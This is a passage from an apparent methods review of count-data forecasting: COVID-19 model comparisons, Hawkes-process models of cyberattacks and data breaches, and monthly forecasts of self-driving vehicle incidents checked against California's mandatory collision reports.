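The notes to that draft also show that an apparent effect can depend on which data and model terms are included. The researchers first removed forecasts for weeks with anomalous data and then put them back, which added 9,864 scores to the original 78,277. Model structure still had no visible effect in the main analysis. But in a version without the term for the individual model, restoring the forecasts lowered the p-value for the advantage of single-country models from 0.39 to 0.02, so anyone who had run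 only that version might have reported a significant finding.

Averaging across horizons could also hide a difference between the model families, for example if mechanistic models did worse than statistical ones at one week and better at four. Sherratt and colleagues say that they probably did not adjust fully for interactions of this kind. Their result extends the six-state finding to many more models and to real-time forecasts, but it does not rule out an advantage for one family at a particular horizon or in a particular phase of the epidemic.

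### Models against people in Germany and Poland

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) examined fewer forecasts in more detail in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. Every Monday for 21 weeks, from October 2020 to March 2021, they submitted forecasts to a German and Polish hub that later largely merged into the European one. They could use only the data available that day, but this made little difference because officials hardly revised the weekly totals. The exception was one day in October when Germany at first reported no cases and later added 2,467.

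Their renewal model was a version of EpiNow2 that held the reproduction number constant after the forecast date. They used it for cases and, separately, for deaths. A second model, for deaths only, relied on the delay between a case report and a death. Its core is a weighted sum, or convolution:

$$E[D_t] = f \sum_{j} g_j \, C_{t-j}$$

$D_t$ is the number of deaths on day $t$, $C_{t-j}$ is the number of cases reported $j$ days earlier, $f$ is the share of reported cases that end in death, and $g_j$ is the share of those deaths that occur $j$ days after the report. If most deaths come two or more weeks after the report, next week's deaths depend almost entirely on cases already reported. For deaths four weeks ahead, many of the relevant cases have not happened yet, so the convolution model had to use the renewal model's forecasts of them.

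The human competitors were 32 volunteers, 17 of whom called themselves experts in forecasting or epidemiology. They entered their forecasts in a web application, which showed them past counts and a default forecast that repeated the latest one. Most took part only once, so a typical crowd forecast combined six people. The researchers compared everything with the median ensemble of the other teams' models, five on average. The table shows each method's weighted interval score two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's score:

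| Method | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |
| Ensemble of other teams | 1 | 1 |

The crowd had the best scores for cases at every horizon from one to four weeks, and the ensemble had the best scores for deaths. The convolution model beat the crowd on deaths one and two weeks ahead but did worse at three and four weeks, when it depended increasingly on the renewal model's case forecasts. The renewal model also became less useful at longer horizons. Adding it alone to the ensemble increased the error for cases by 2% at three weeks and by 6% at four.

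These averages depend heavily on a few large errors. In November 2020, German cases stopped rising, and every method forecast far too many. The renewal model overshot furthest because it extended the recent exponential growth. Its error may have been larger because, until 9 November, the researchers held the reproduction number at its value from two weeks before the forecast, so a forecast from early November extended the growth of mid-October.

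Missed peaks also worsen the score more than missed troughs when it is calculated on raw counts. Suppose cases have grown by 25% a week to 100,000 and then start falling by 10% a week. A model that assumes continued growth will forecast 156,250 cases for the second week, when only 81,000 occur, an error of about 75,000. If cases have instead been falling by 10% a week to 10,000 and then start growing by 25%, a model that assumes continued decline will forecast 8,100 when 15,625 occur, an error of about 7,500. In both examples the larger number is almost twice the smaller, but the error is ten times as large for the missed peak. Bosse and colleagues scored raw counts, and all their methods were penalised more for overestimates than for underestimates. The renewal model's 40% deficit might have been smaller on a logarithmic scale.

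The crowd adapted to the change in the case trend in November faster than any model. The volunteers may have known that Germany had begun a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing criteria on 11 November. The tighter criteria lowered reported cases without changing the spread of the disease, since fewer tests find fewer cases. In a renewal model, this drop would register as a fall in transmission, and only after it had appeared in the data.

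The volunteers were much too confident, however. Their 90% intervals for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The renewal model's intervals widened quickly with the horizon and were about as well calibrated as the ensemble's. Part of the crowd's advantage over the renewal model came from combining several people's forecasts, whereas the renewal model was used on its own.

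In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up in the summer of 2021, some participants forecast the reproduction number instead of cases, and EpiNow2 converted their forecasts into cases and deaths. The converted forecasts did about as well as direct human forecasts for cases, but worse for deaths. The renewal equation apparently did little harm to case forecasts when people supplied the future reproduction number, so the renewal model's poor forecasts in Germany probably came from holding that number constant.

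The German and Polish study does not settle whether statistical models are better, because it tested none separately and its ensemble mixed several kinds of model. Bosse (2024) describes the renewal model as "minimally-tuned", and the researchers deliberately left its forecasts unadjusted even when they looked wrong. The comparison also covered only 42 case forecasts per horizon and about two dozen death forecasts. The ensemble's lead over individual models is uncertain too, since *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers the hub's first ten weeks and 13 teams, found that the ensemble had good coverage but did not clearly beat them.

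### 324 simulated outbreaks

A real pandemic provides one history per country, and neighbouring countries have similar ones. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, avoided this problem by simulating outbreaks in Covasim, an agent-based program. They gave it a million people with Sweden's age structure and a disease like COVID-19. They then varied four properties of the disease, each of which they halved, left alone or doubled:

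- the time from first symptoms to severe illness
- the time that people without symptoms take to recover
- the share of infected people who develop symptoms
- the share of those people who become severely ill

The simulations covered 3⁴ = 81 diseases. Each spread under four patterns of movement: constant, seasonal, interrupted by sudden lockdowns, or copied from a Swedish region during the pandemic. This gave 81 × 4 = 324 outbreaks. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days later.

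Seven of the models were mechanistic, all of the compartmental kind. In the simplest version, the number of infectious people $I$ and of hospital patients $H$ change as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{S I}{N} - (\gamma_i + h) I, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = h I - \gamma_h H$$

$S$ is the number of people still susceptible and $N$ the whole population. $\beta$ sets how fast the infection spreads, $h$ how fast infectious people enter hospital, and $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_h$ how fast infectious and hospitalised people recover. If $\beta$ is 0.25 a day and $\gamma_i + h$ is 0.125, each infectious person infects two others at first. Once only half the population is susceptible, people become infected as fast as others recover or enter hospital, and the number of infectious people peaks. The model can predict this peak from the growing share of people who have had the disease, but a renewal forecast with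 a constant reproduction number can't unless the modeller adds this effect.

The other seven models were statistical. Four were autoregressions, including a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts hospital patients, new infections and mobility together from the recent values of all three. Two fitted exponential curves, and the last was a baseline that repeated the average of the past seven days.

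Béchade and colleagues ranked the models by weighted interval score for every forecast and scaled the ranks from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). All seven mechanistic models had better average ranks at 14 days than at 7, while all four autoregressions had worse ones. The table below averages the published ranks within each group. It also shows results on real hospital data from 2020, but that ranking included the ensembles, so ranks in the upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable.

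| Data | Models | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outbreaks | Four autoregressions | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Simulated outbreaks | Seven mechanistic models | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real data, five countries | Four autoregressions | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Real data, five countries | Seven mechanistic models | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the simulations, the mechanistic models almost caught up with the autoregressions in the second week. If the exponential curves and the baseline count as statistical, the mechanistic models overtook the statistical ones, with an average rank of 0.45 against 0.48. The VAR was still the best single model at both horizons. Ranks are relative, so a better rank at 14 days does not mean a smaller error. The typical percentage error grew for every model, but it less than doubled for five of the seven mechanistic models and more than tripled for the VAR.

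### Did the simulation favour its own kind?

Covasim tracks individual people rather than compartments, so none of the 14 models had exactly the form that produced the data. But the mechanistic models shared its main assumptions that people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered, and that an outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect. Each simulated outbreak ran until everyone had recovered, which usually took less than 300 days. Real waves in 2020 usually ended while most people were still susceptible, largely because governments imposed restrictions and people avoided contact. Compartmental models therefore have a clear advantage on the simulated outbreaks, but a much smaller one on the real waves.

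Some of the mechanistic models also started with recovery times from Covasim's settings, 8 days for ordinary cases and 18 for severe ones, but this helped surprisingly little. At 14 days, the version with both times fixed had a slightly better average rank than the version that estimated both (0.44 against 0.46), but its single-number forecasts ranked worse (0.47 against 0.41). One reason may be that the fixed times were often wrong, since the researchers had halved or doubled the recovery time of people without symptoms in two-thirds of the outbreaks.

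The VAR also had an advantage, because it received exact daily infection counts with no delay. Its forecasts got worse when Béchade and colleagues delayed these counts or added noise to them. A mechanistic model that used mobility but not infections was less sensitive to delays. It even improved when the mobility data changed less often, which the researchers could not explain. The simulation helped mechanistic and statistical models in different ways, so its ranking of individual models is a weak guide to how they would rank in a real epidemic.

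In real data from Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States, the mechanistic models' average rank did not improve when the forecast horizon increased from 7 to 14 days, and the autoregressions ranked ahead of them at both horizons. This suggests that the mechanistic models improved in the simulations in part because the simulations favored them, and that this advantage was important. The evidence is thin, with fewer than a hundred forecast dates in total.

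This test also included a simple baseline that the six-state comparison lacked, a forecast of "the same as last week". At 7 days, 10 of the other 13 models had a smaller average percentage error than the baseline's 26%. At 14 days, only one did, a mechanistic model with an error of 31% against the baseline's 38%. The best autoregression had 44%. Percentage error favours flat forecasts because only overestimates can have errors above 100%. On the weighted interval score, five models had a better average rank than the baseline at 14 days, and four of them were autoregressions. Neither family reliably beat the baseline at 14 days.

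The median ensemble of all 14 models had an error of 14% at 7 days and 27% at 14 days, lower than any single model's. An adaptive ensemble had the best overall rank on simulated data. It used the current reproduction number to select five models that had done well under similar conditions in the simulations.

The 2025 preprint tested the ensembles on real data from Sweden alone. The adaptive ensemble, which used a rule learned from simulated outbreaks, had an average score of 73.8 at 7 days, slightly better than the simpler median ensemble's 77.4. Béchade and colleagues concluded that the simulated results also held for real data. The published version added the other four countries, and the median ensemble did better on most measures.

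In the simulations, the more the 14 models' forecasts differed from one another, the larger the median ensemble's error tended to be a week later, with a correlation of 0.51. Some ensembles were accurate even when their members disagreed widely, so disagreement is a reason for caution but does not show how large the error will be.

### Horizon, target and phase

Recent counts become less informative as the horizon grows, but the evidence suggests that mechanistic models gain on statistical ones only when they include whatever ends the wave. The simulated outbreaks slowed as people became immune, which compartmental models could anticipate. The German wave of November 2020 slowed under a lockdown, and the renewal model, which assumed constant transmission, did worse at longer horizons. For forecasts up to two weeks ahead, neither type of model had a dependable advantage on real data in any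 of these studies.

The choice of target had a clearer effect. Deaths follow cases after a fairly stable delay, and by using that delay the convolution model forecast deaths far better than a renewal model that used only past deaths. Adding it improved the other teams' ensemble at every horizon, even though its own scores were worse than theirs. The useful knowledge was about the delay, so a regression of deaths on earlier cases could use it without any theory of how people infect one another. For cases, which have no such early signal in the same record, news about policy and testing probably helped human forecasters more than theory helped the models.

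In the simulations, the ranking also changed with the phase of the epidemic. The VAR did best when the reproduction number was above 1.2 but ranked behind six other models when it was between 0.5 and 0.8. The mechanistic model with mobility data was best when the reproduction number was below 0.5 but only eighth when it was between 1.2 and 3. The division between growth and decline is less clear in real forecasts. In the six US states, the Gaussian process, a statistical model, predicted declines best.

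Even a Gaussian process can forecast poorly near a peak. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* describes one that modelled the growth rate of COVID-19 hospital numbers instead of their level. Including it raised the error of combined forecasts by up to 50% around December, as pressure on hospitals neared its peak, although it did better than average late in the season. The model can behave oddly when growth is close to zero, as it is at a peak. How a model is built seems to matter at least as much as the family it belongs to. In the current US hub for COVID-19 hospital admissions, the best individual entries include an autoregression, a machine-learning model and a renewal model, according to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*.

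Evidence on outbreaks with few cases is much scarcer. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* covers a disease with far fewer cases than COVID-19, but it compares mathematical models with experts rather than mechanistic models with statistical ones. Earlier work summarised by Bosse and colleagues suggests that human forecasters need a record of past outbreaks to draw on. People beat computer models on two US influenza seasons, but did slightly worse than the models on the 2014–15 chikungunya outbreak in the Americas, where the disease was almost unknown.

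Béchade and colleagues dropped 44% of the forecasts for the Swedish simulations because they were for days with fewer than ten patients in hospital. Otherwise, they explain, the top-ranked model would have been whichever did well when the disease was hardly spreading. Monthly counts of self-driving incidents would all fall below this cut-off, so the Swedish results, like those of the six-state test of sharp rises, support no conclusions about them.

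## Cyberattacks and data breaches

Records of cyberattacks have much in common with records of AI incidents. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) notes that there is no agreed definition of a cyberattack and that firms have an incentive to hide the attacks they suffer. The nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse keeps a widely used American record of data breaches, drawn from attorneys general, government agencies, nonprofit websites and the media. Some attacks, such as computer worms, spread from victim to victim, but many are unrelated. Researchers still often describe attacks with the Hawkes process, a contagion-type model, so their work shows how such models perform on reported events that need not cause one another.

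### The Hawkes process

A Hawkes process describes events by their rate, which is the number expected per unit of time at a given moment. Part of the rate is constant, and past events add the rest:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + n \sum_{t_i < t} h(t - t_i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of past events. The curve $h$ has a total area of 1 and describes how an event's influence fades. The branching ratio $n$ is the average number of events that each event triggers directly.

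For counts by day or week, the formula becomes

$$E[I_t] = \mu + n \sum_{j} w_j \, I_{t-j}$$

This is the renewal equation with a background rate added and the branching ratio in place of the reproduction number. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) makes the same link in continuous time.

Like the constant in an autoregression, the background rate keeps forecasts from settling at zero and sets the long-run mean $m$. Since $m = \mu + nm$,

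$$m = \frac{\mu}{1 - n}$$

This works only for a branching ratio below 1. Above 1 the counts keep growing, as they do with a reproduction number above 1.

Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, use a Hawkes process to work out how much an organisation should spend on security. They assume a background rate of 27 attacks a year. Each attack raises the rate by 9 a year, and this increase decays at a rate of 15 a year, so it halves in about 17 days. On average, one attack directly triggers 9/15 = 0.6 others. The long-run mean is 27 / (1 − 0.6) = 67.5 attacks a year, and earlier attacks trigger 60% of them.

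Suppose a burst of attacks pushes the rate to 135 a year, twice the long-run mean. With these numbers, the expected rate falls to 108 after one month and 71 after six. The forecast for the whole year is 79 attacks, only 17% above the mean. Self-excitation can therefore greatly change next week's forecast while having very little effect on next year's. In *Probabilistic modeling of car traffic accidents*, Göttlich, Schillinger and Tosin (2024) similarly argue that a Hawkes process suits only short-term patterns in road accidents, because each accident's influence typically fades fast.

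### Two forecasts, few comparisons

Callegaro and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, but they cite empirical studies in support of the model. One of these, *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020), uses the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data. According to a conference talk by the same researchers, *Predicting Cyber-Attacks using the 'Hawkes' R Package*, the database then held 8,871 US breaches from 2005 to 2018. The researchers fitted the model to 2010–2016 and forecast 2017, and they allowed hacking to trigger theft or loss and vice versa.

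The forecasts were good for hacking but poor for breaches caused by theft and loss, which had been declining. A constant background rate cannot reproduce that decline, so the researchers suggest one that falls over time. The talk shows the forecasts only in charts, without scores or competing forecasts from a Poisson model or an autoregression.

The fitted values also raise doubts about what the model measures. For theft and loss, they imply a branching ratio of 0.76/1.94, or about 0.39. This would mean that every ten stolen laptops or lost files trigger about four more, often at unrelated organisations. If the unit of time is a day, as the number of breaches suggests, the triggering effect halves in about nine hours, but the database gives only dates. It seems more likely that some breaches were recorded in batches.

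In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) instead used Hackmageddon, a record of significant attacks that Paolo Passeri selects from public reports. Hackmageddon lists 1,310 attacks for 2018, 2,528 for 2021 and 2,649 for 2022. They fitted their models to 2021 and used the earlier years as history.

Their model has a second source of clusters. Each newly published software vulnerability, a flaw that attackers could exploit, raises the attack rate for a while. They tried three lists of vulnerabilities: those named in Hackmageddon, those that a US agency knows attackers have exploited, and the much larger National Vulnerability Database, excluding its less severe entries.

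| Vulnerabilities in the model | Number in 2021 | Branching ratio | Long-run mean, attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 | 6.93 |
| Named in Hackmageddon | 128 | 0.58 | 6.90 |
| Known to be exploited | 175 | 0.56 | 6.98 |
| National Vulnerability Database | 17,829 | 0.36 | 6.96 |

All four versions imply almost the same number of attacks, but they differ in the share triggered by earlier attacks. With a branching ratio of 0.61, preventing one attack would avert 1 / (1 − 0.61), or about 2.6, including those it would have triggered. With a ratio of 0.36, it would avert only about 1.6. This difference would matter to an insurer deciding how much to spend on stopping the spread of an attack, but it would have little effect on forecasts of yearly totals.

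Boumezoued and colleagues then simulated 2022 10,000 times with each list of vulnerabilities and compared the results with the actual total. They judged that the simulations captured the dynamics of the attacks, but they gave no forecast score and did not compare the model with a Poisson model or an autoregression. Their published figures allow a rough comparison:

| Forecast for 2022 | Attacks | Error |
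|---|---|---|
| Hawkes process with the largest list | 2,540 | −109 |
| Same total as in 2021 | 2,528 | −121 |
| 2021 total plus the previous year's rise | 2,735 | +86 |
| Actual total | 2,649 | |

The Hawkes forecast is the long-run mean multiplied by 365, which is almost the same as repeating the 2021 total. Extending the trend was slightly more accurate.

The Hawkes process did have an advantage in estimating uncertainty. Because triggered attacks come in clusters, the variance of a yearly total is roughly the mean divided by $(1-n)^2$, where $n$ is the branching ratio. With $n = 0.36$, the 90% interval is about 2,410 to 2,670, which contains the actual total. A Poisson forecast with the same mean has an interval of about 2,460 to 2,620, which misses it. A negative binomial distribution could also produce the wider interval without assuming attacks trigger one another. But with only one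 year to compare, none of these differences shows which method is better.

The simulations also assumed that new vulnerabilities would keep appearing at the 2021 rate of about 49 a day, but the number rose to 22,288 in 2022, or 61 a day. With the correct number, the model would have forecast about 2,820 attacks and had a larger error. This suggests that the vulnerability term partly measures something else. For example, if both databases have fewer entries at weekends, the vulnerability data could improve the fit just because they follow the working week.

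### False self-excitation

A model with a constant background rate can fit a long run of high counts only through self-excitation, in which events trigger further events. If the background rate itself has changed, the model overestimates self-excitation.

Suppose a state records an average of 2 breaches a month for a year. A new law then forces firms to disclose more of them, and the average rises to 10 a month for the next year. No breach triggers another, and the monthly counts vary around these averages with only Poisson scatter. High months still tend to follow high months, because most of them come after the law. If we used least squares to fit these counts with a Hawkes process in which each month affects only the next, we would typically estimate a background rate of about 2.3 a month and a branching ratio of about 0.67, even though the true branching ratio is zero.

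*Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) shows how large this error can be. The paper disputes a claim that financial markets have a branching ratio near 1, meaning that almost every price change results from earlier ones. To test the method, Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent price changes for each trading day, at that day's actual average rate, and fitted a Hawkes process to two months at a time. The true ratio was zero, but the estimates stayed close to 1 for most of the period from 1998 to 2012.

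Smaller changes in the background rate also caused large errors. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated series with a true ratio of 0.5 and background rates that differed by 40%, the estimate was 0.9, and with a difference of 60% it reached 1. Recording events in batches also inflated the estimate. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at an average of seven a second, grouped them by the second and then treated their times as accurate to the millisecond. The estimated ratio was 0.856, although the true value was again zero.

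The false models passed a standard check of fit, which uses the fitted rate to rescale the time between events and tests whether the result looks like a Poisson process with a rate of 1. Boumezoued and colleagues relied on a check of this kind for Hackmageddon, and their model with the largest list of vulnerabilities passed (p = 0.17). Passing shows that the model can describe the timing of the attacks, but not that the attacks trigger one another.

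They also point to a correlation of 0.91 between the number of attacks in one month and the next. Growth in the number of recorded attacks can account for nearly all of this correlation. If attacks were independent and occurred at each year's average rate, which rose from 109 a month in 2018 to 221 a month in 2022, the correlation would still be about 0.89.

Boumezoued and colleagues added vulnerabilities as external events to guard against false self-excitation. In a simulated example with a true branching ratio of 0.71, leaving out the external events raised the estimate to 1.04, while including them gave 0.69. This remedy requires a record of the outside cause. Another remedy is to let the background rate vary over time. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that models of financial data overestimated the branching ratio when their background rate was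 constant or changed too smoothly. But a background rate that can follow every fluctuation in the data will also absorb real triggering.

The timing of events within a cluster can help distinguish triggered events from an outside surge, because triggered events follow their causes with typical delays and events from a surge do not. Sornette simulated records with a true branching ratio of 0.65 and a temporary fivefold rise in the background rate. A method that allowed only for changes in triggering wrongly found a period with a ratio above 1 in just 2.5% of the records. Allowing for a change in the background rate as well reduced this to 0.5%.

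This protection depends on knowing how long an event's influence lasts. In a related test, assuming twice the true duration raised the share of false alarms from 4% to 34%. The test also counts only estimates clearly above 1 as false alarms, so it misses smaller overestimates. In one simulated record of 308 events, the estimate during the surge was 0.96 instead of 0.65. A list of breach dates does not show how long a breach's influence lasts. For the 2015 South Korean outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, Sornette could use an independent estimate that symptoms in one patient followed those in the previous one by 12.6 days on average.

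### Real triggering and useful forecasts

Some cyberattacks lead to others, because malware can spread through connected systems and criminals can learn from a successful attack which flaw to exploit. Hackmageddon links 30 attacks to a single flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, with targets ranging from Belgium's defence ministry to Minecraft servers. The flaw is a common cause of all 30, but early attacks may also have encouraged later ones. The dates alone are not enough to tell how many attackers copied others and how many read the same security notice.

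Mistaking the cause of the high counts may not matter for a short forecast. In the disclosure law example, the mistaken Hawkes process forecasts 2.3 + 0.67 × 10 = 9 breaches after a month with 10. This is close to the true expected number of 10, while the average over both years is only 6, because the model correctly predicts that the high counts will continue. The mistake matters more at longer horizons. The model treats the high counts as a burst that will die down, so its forecast for six months later is about 7, although the law is still in force and the expected number is still 10.

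An autoregression can use the same persistence without assuming that one incident triggers another. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) cites earlier work that found autocorrelation in both the sizes of hacking breaches and the times between them, so past values give some information about future ones. A Hawkes process, however, can use exact dates instead of grouping rare events into months. It can also include outside shocks. In a talk on cyber-risk, Hillairet (2026) presents a version whose background rate jumps at random when someone discloses a vulnerability. Forecasting with this version requires predicting the number of future disclosures.

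## Self-driving vehicle incidents

Incidents involving self-driving vehicles are better documented than those involving most AI systems. Known companies operate the vehicles, and California requires those companies to report their collisions and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues chose these vehicles for the first of their two case studies because they could check the AI Incident Database against the mandatory reports. Their series runs from July 2014 to February 2025, with no incidents in 57% of months and at most four in any month.

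The 75 incidents are a mixed group. Some involve Teslas that a human driver was supposed to supervise. One concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and another involves the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. Each counts as one incident, as does the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

### Counting crashes and counting articles

In their general account of the method, Abraham and colleagues give the variance of monthly incident counts as 12 to 14 times the mean, which, as explained earlier, cannot be right. In their detailed analysis of vehicle incidents, they report a variance of 0.75 and a mean of 0.62, a ratio of only 1.2.

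The two figures describe different series. The lower one is based on incidents, which the researchers assigned to the month when they happened. The higher one comes from an analysis they call "report-date-based". This could mean incidents counted by report date, but their data-processing steps refer to monthly counts of reports. The size of the variance also supports this reading. The 565 reports average 4.4 a month, so a variance 12 to 14 times the mean would be 53 to 62. This is of the same order as the residual variance of 64.85 for the forecasting model in the general account. A series of incidents that averages 0.6 a month would have a variance of only about 8, even at the higher ratio.

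To see how press coverage could produce such a ratio, suppose crashes are completely independent, nine in ten of them lead to 5 reports and the tenth leads to 30. The average is then 7.5 reports per crash, the same as in the database. If all the reports on a crash appear in the same month, and $N$ is the number of reports per crash, the ratio of variance to mean is

$$\frac{E[N^2]}{E[N]} = \frac{0.9 \times 5^2 + 0.1 \times 30^2}{7.5} = 15$$

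Uneven press coverage alone can therefore produce the high variance-to-mean ratio. A researcher who fitted a Hawkes process to the reports could easily mistake this for contagion. By the variance formula used earlier for cyberattacks, a ratio of 12 to 14 would require a branching ratio of 0.71 to 0.73, which would mean that earlier events triggered about seven in ten of the reported incidents. This reasonably describes how news coverage spreads, but not how crashes happen.

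For the incidents themselves, the same formula gives a branching ratio of about 0.09. Even that may be too high, because a slow rise in the number of incidents also adds to the variance. Abraham and colleagues found that the expected count grew by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). Once their model allowed for this trend, a negative binomial distribution fitted hardly any better than a Poisson.

The choice of series reverses the trend, which was downward when the researchers counted by report date. One possible reason is that the first serious crashes attracted far more coverage than later ones, so reports fell even as incidents became more frequent. A forecast of one series based on the trend in the other would get the direction wrong.

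The researchers considered fitting a Hawkes process but judged the data too sparse for reliable estimates. In a rough calculation that assumes incidents can trigger others only in the following month, the branching ratio equals the correlation between one month's count and the next. With 128 months of data, that correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the estimate could easily be off by 0.17 in either direction. This is precise enough to detect a ratio of 0.6, like the one in the cyberattack data, but not to distinguish 0.1 from zero.

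### A forecast of 0.8 incidents a month

Abraham and colleagues forecast the incidents for the 12 months from March 2025 to February 2026. They used ARIMA(0,1,1), a relative of the SARIMA model in the six-state COVID-19 comparison. It describes the change from one month to the next:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = e_t + \theta e_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the count in month $t$, $e_t$ is the model's prediction error for that month, and $\theta$ is a coefficient that the researchers estimated at −0.954. With this value, the rule for the next forecast becomes

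$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 0.046\, y_t + 0.954\, \hat{y}_t$$

The newest month therefore gets a weight of about 5%, and the previous forecast gets the rest. Because the previous forecast was built the same way, the result is a weighted average of all past months. A month's weight halves about every 15 months, and the last four years account for 90% of the total weight.

The forecast was 0.8 incidents for every month of the year. Averaging the 39 incidents in the database from December 2020 to November 2024, a much simpler method, gives almost the same number (0.81 a month).

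The latest count had a small effect on the forecast. After the researchers' correction for late reports, February 2025 had four incidents, the highest number in the series. This raised the forecast from about 0.65 to 0.8. If February had had no incidents, the forecast would have been about 0.62.

A coefficient this close to −1 suggests that little of the month-to-month variation was predictable. If counts vary independently around a fixed average, the differences between successive months follow this model with a coefficient of exactly −1. The best forecast is then the average, whatever happened last month. A model with a fixed average fitted the data almost as well as the one the researchers chose.

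The 95% interval of −0.9 to 2.5 incidents comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.87, which assigns an 18% probability to a negative number of incidents. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend models designed for count data.

A Poisson distribution with the same mean avoids this. It gives the following probabilities for a single month:

| Incidents | Probability |
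|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 or more | 1% |

For one month, the forecast gives an average of 0.8 incidents and a 95% interval of 0 to 3, with at most 2.5% of the probability on either side. For the whole year, it gives an average of 9.6 incidents and an interval of 4 to 16, provided that the monthly rate stays at 0.8. Whether the rate stays constant matters more than the shape of the distribution. The ARIMA interval hardly widens over the 12 months, because under that model next February is almost as predictable as next month.

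The researchers chose the model by how well it fitted past data, with a penalty for extra parameters. They did not publish a backtest or a comparison with a simple average, so there is no evidence that the ARIMA forecast is more accurate than the average it resembles.

### What a renewal model would forecast

No published study seems to have applied a renewal model to these incidents. With the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 applied to months, a reproduction number of 1 and no background rate, such a model would forecast zero incidents indefinitely after three months without any. If each month independently has a 0.57 chance of having no incidents, the chance that three given consecutive months have none is 0.57³, or about 19%.

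Longer weights would make the model reach zero less often, only about once in a thousand months if they covered 12 months. But with a reproduction number of 1, the model would then be a weighted average of the past year, and the idea of infection would add nothing.

To match a long-run mean of 0.8 and a ratio of variance to mean of 1.2, a version with a background rate needs a rate of about 0.73 incidents a month and a branching ratio of about 0.09. The table compares its forecasts with those of the model without a background rate:

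| Last three months, newest first | No background rate | With background rate | Constant average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.8 |

With the background rate included, the forecasts stay within about a tenth of an incident of the constant average, even after the busiest month on record. Mechanistic and statistical models gave similar results for COVID-19 because both relied on informative recent counts. For self-driving vehicle incidents, they agree because the latest counts are so uninformative that a well-fitted model of either kind gives them little weight.

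### California's mandatory reports

An accurate forecast of incidents in the database could still be a poor guide to the number of collisions on the road. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Each month from 2019 to early 2025, the state received up to 22 reports, while the database gained zero to four incidents.

Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.123 between the two monthly series. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow news coverage raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. They report an overlap of 85 months, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. With 85 independent months, a 95% interval for the unshifted correlation would be about −0.09 to 0.33.

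The correlation is weak partly because the monthly counts are small. Suppose California averages ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and each has the same 8% chance of entering the database. The database would then sample collisions fairly, but the correlation between the two monthly counts would still be only about 0.42. The observed correlation is lower, which suggests that journalists and editors do not pick collisions evenly. The database also includes incidents from other states and some that are not collisions.

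The researchers also assigned every month in each series to one of six phases, which they modelled on the stages of an epidemic. The rules compare the month's count with the average and check whether counts have been rising. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when 9.7% would match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

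A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

The rules for assigning phases cause some of this disagreement. Any month without an incident is assigned to the phase "No Evidenced Occurrence". The database had 46 such months and California had none, so these months could not match. Among the other 39 months, the phases matched in 13, which is somewhat better than the 8 or so expected by chance but still poor.

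A single month's incidents can also change the assigned phase. The researchers classify self-driving vehicles as being in "Rapid Expansion" as of February 2025 because of the four incidents that month, but their forecast puts the vehicles in a calmer phase, "Endemic Mitigated", from March onwards.

The two records differ most clearly on Cruise, which suspended its robotaxis in October 2023. In the state's record, Cruise collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the database, the average count was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference was far from significant (p = 0.71). The researchers attribute the rise to press coverage.

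Small counts also make changes in the collision rate hard to detect. If 8% of collisions reach the database, seven fewer collisions a month means only about half an incident fewer in the database. A forecaster would need a year or more to notice such a change in a monthly count that normally ranges from zero to four, while the state's record showed the drop within three months.

### Miles driven as exposure

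A forecaster can allow for exposure by predicting the number of incidents per mile and multiplying it by the expected mileage. In California, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles from December 2020 to November 2024, and the database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. At that rate, a month with 1.05 million miles, the peak reached in August 2023, would average 1.75 incidents, and a month with half that mileage would average 0.88.

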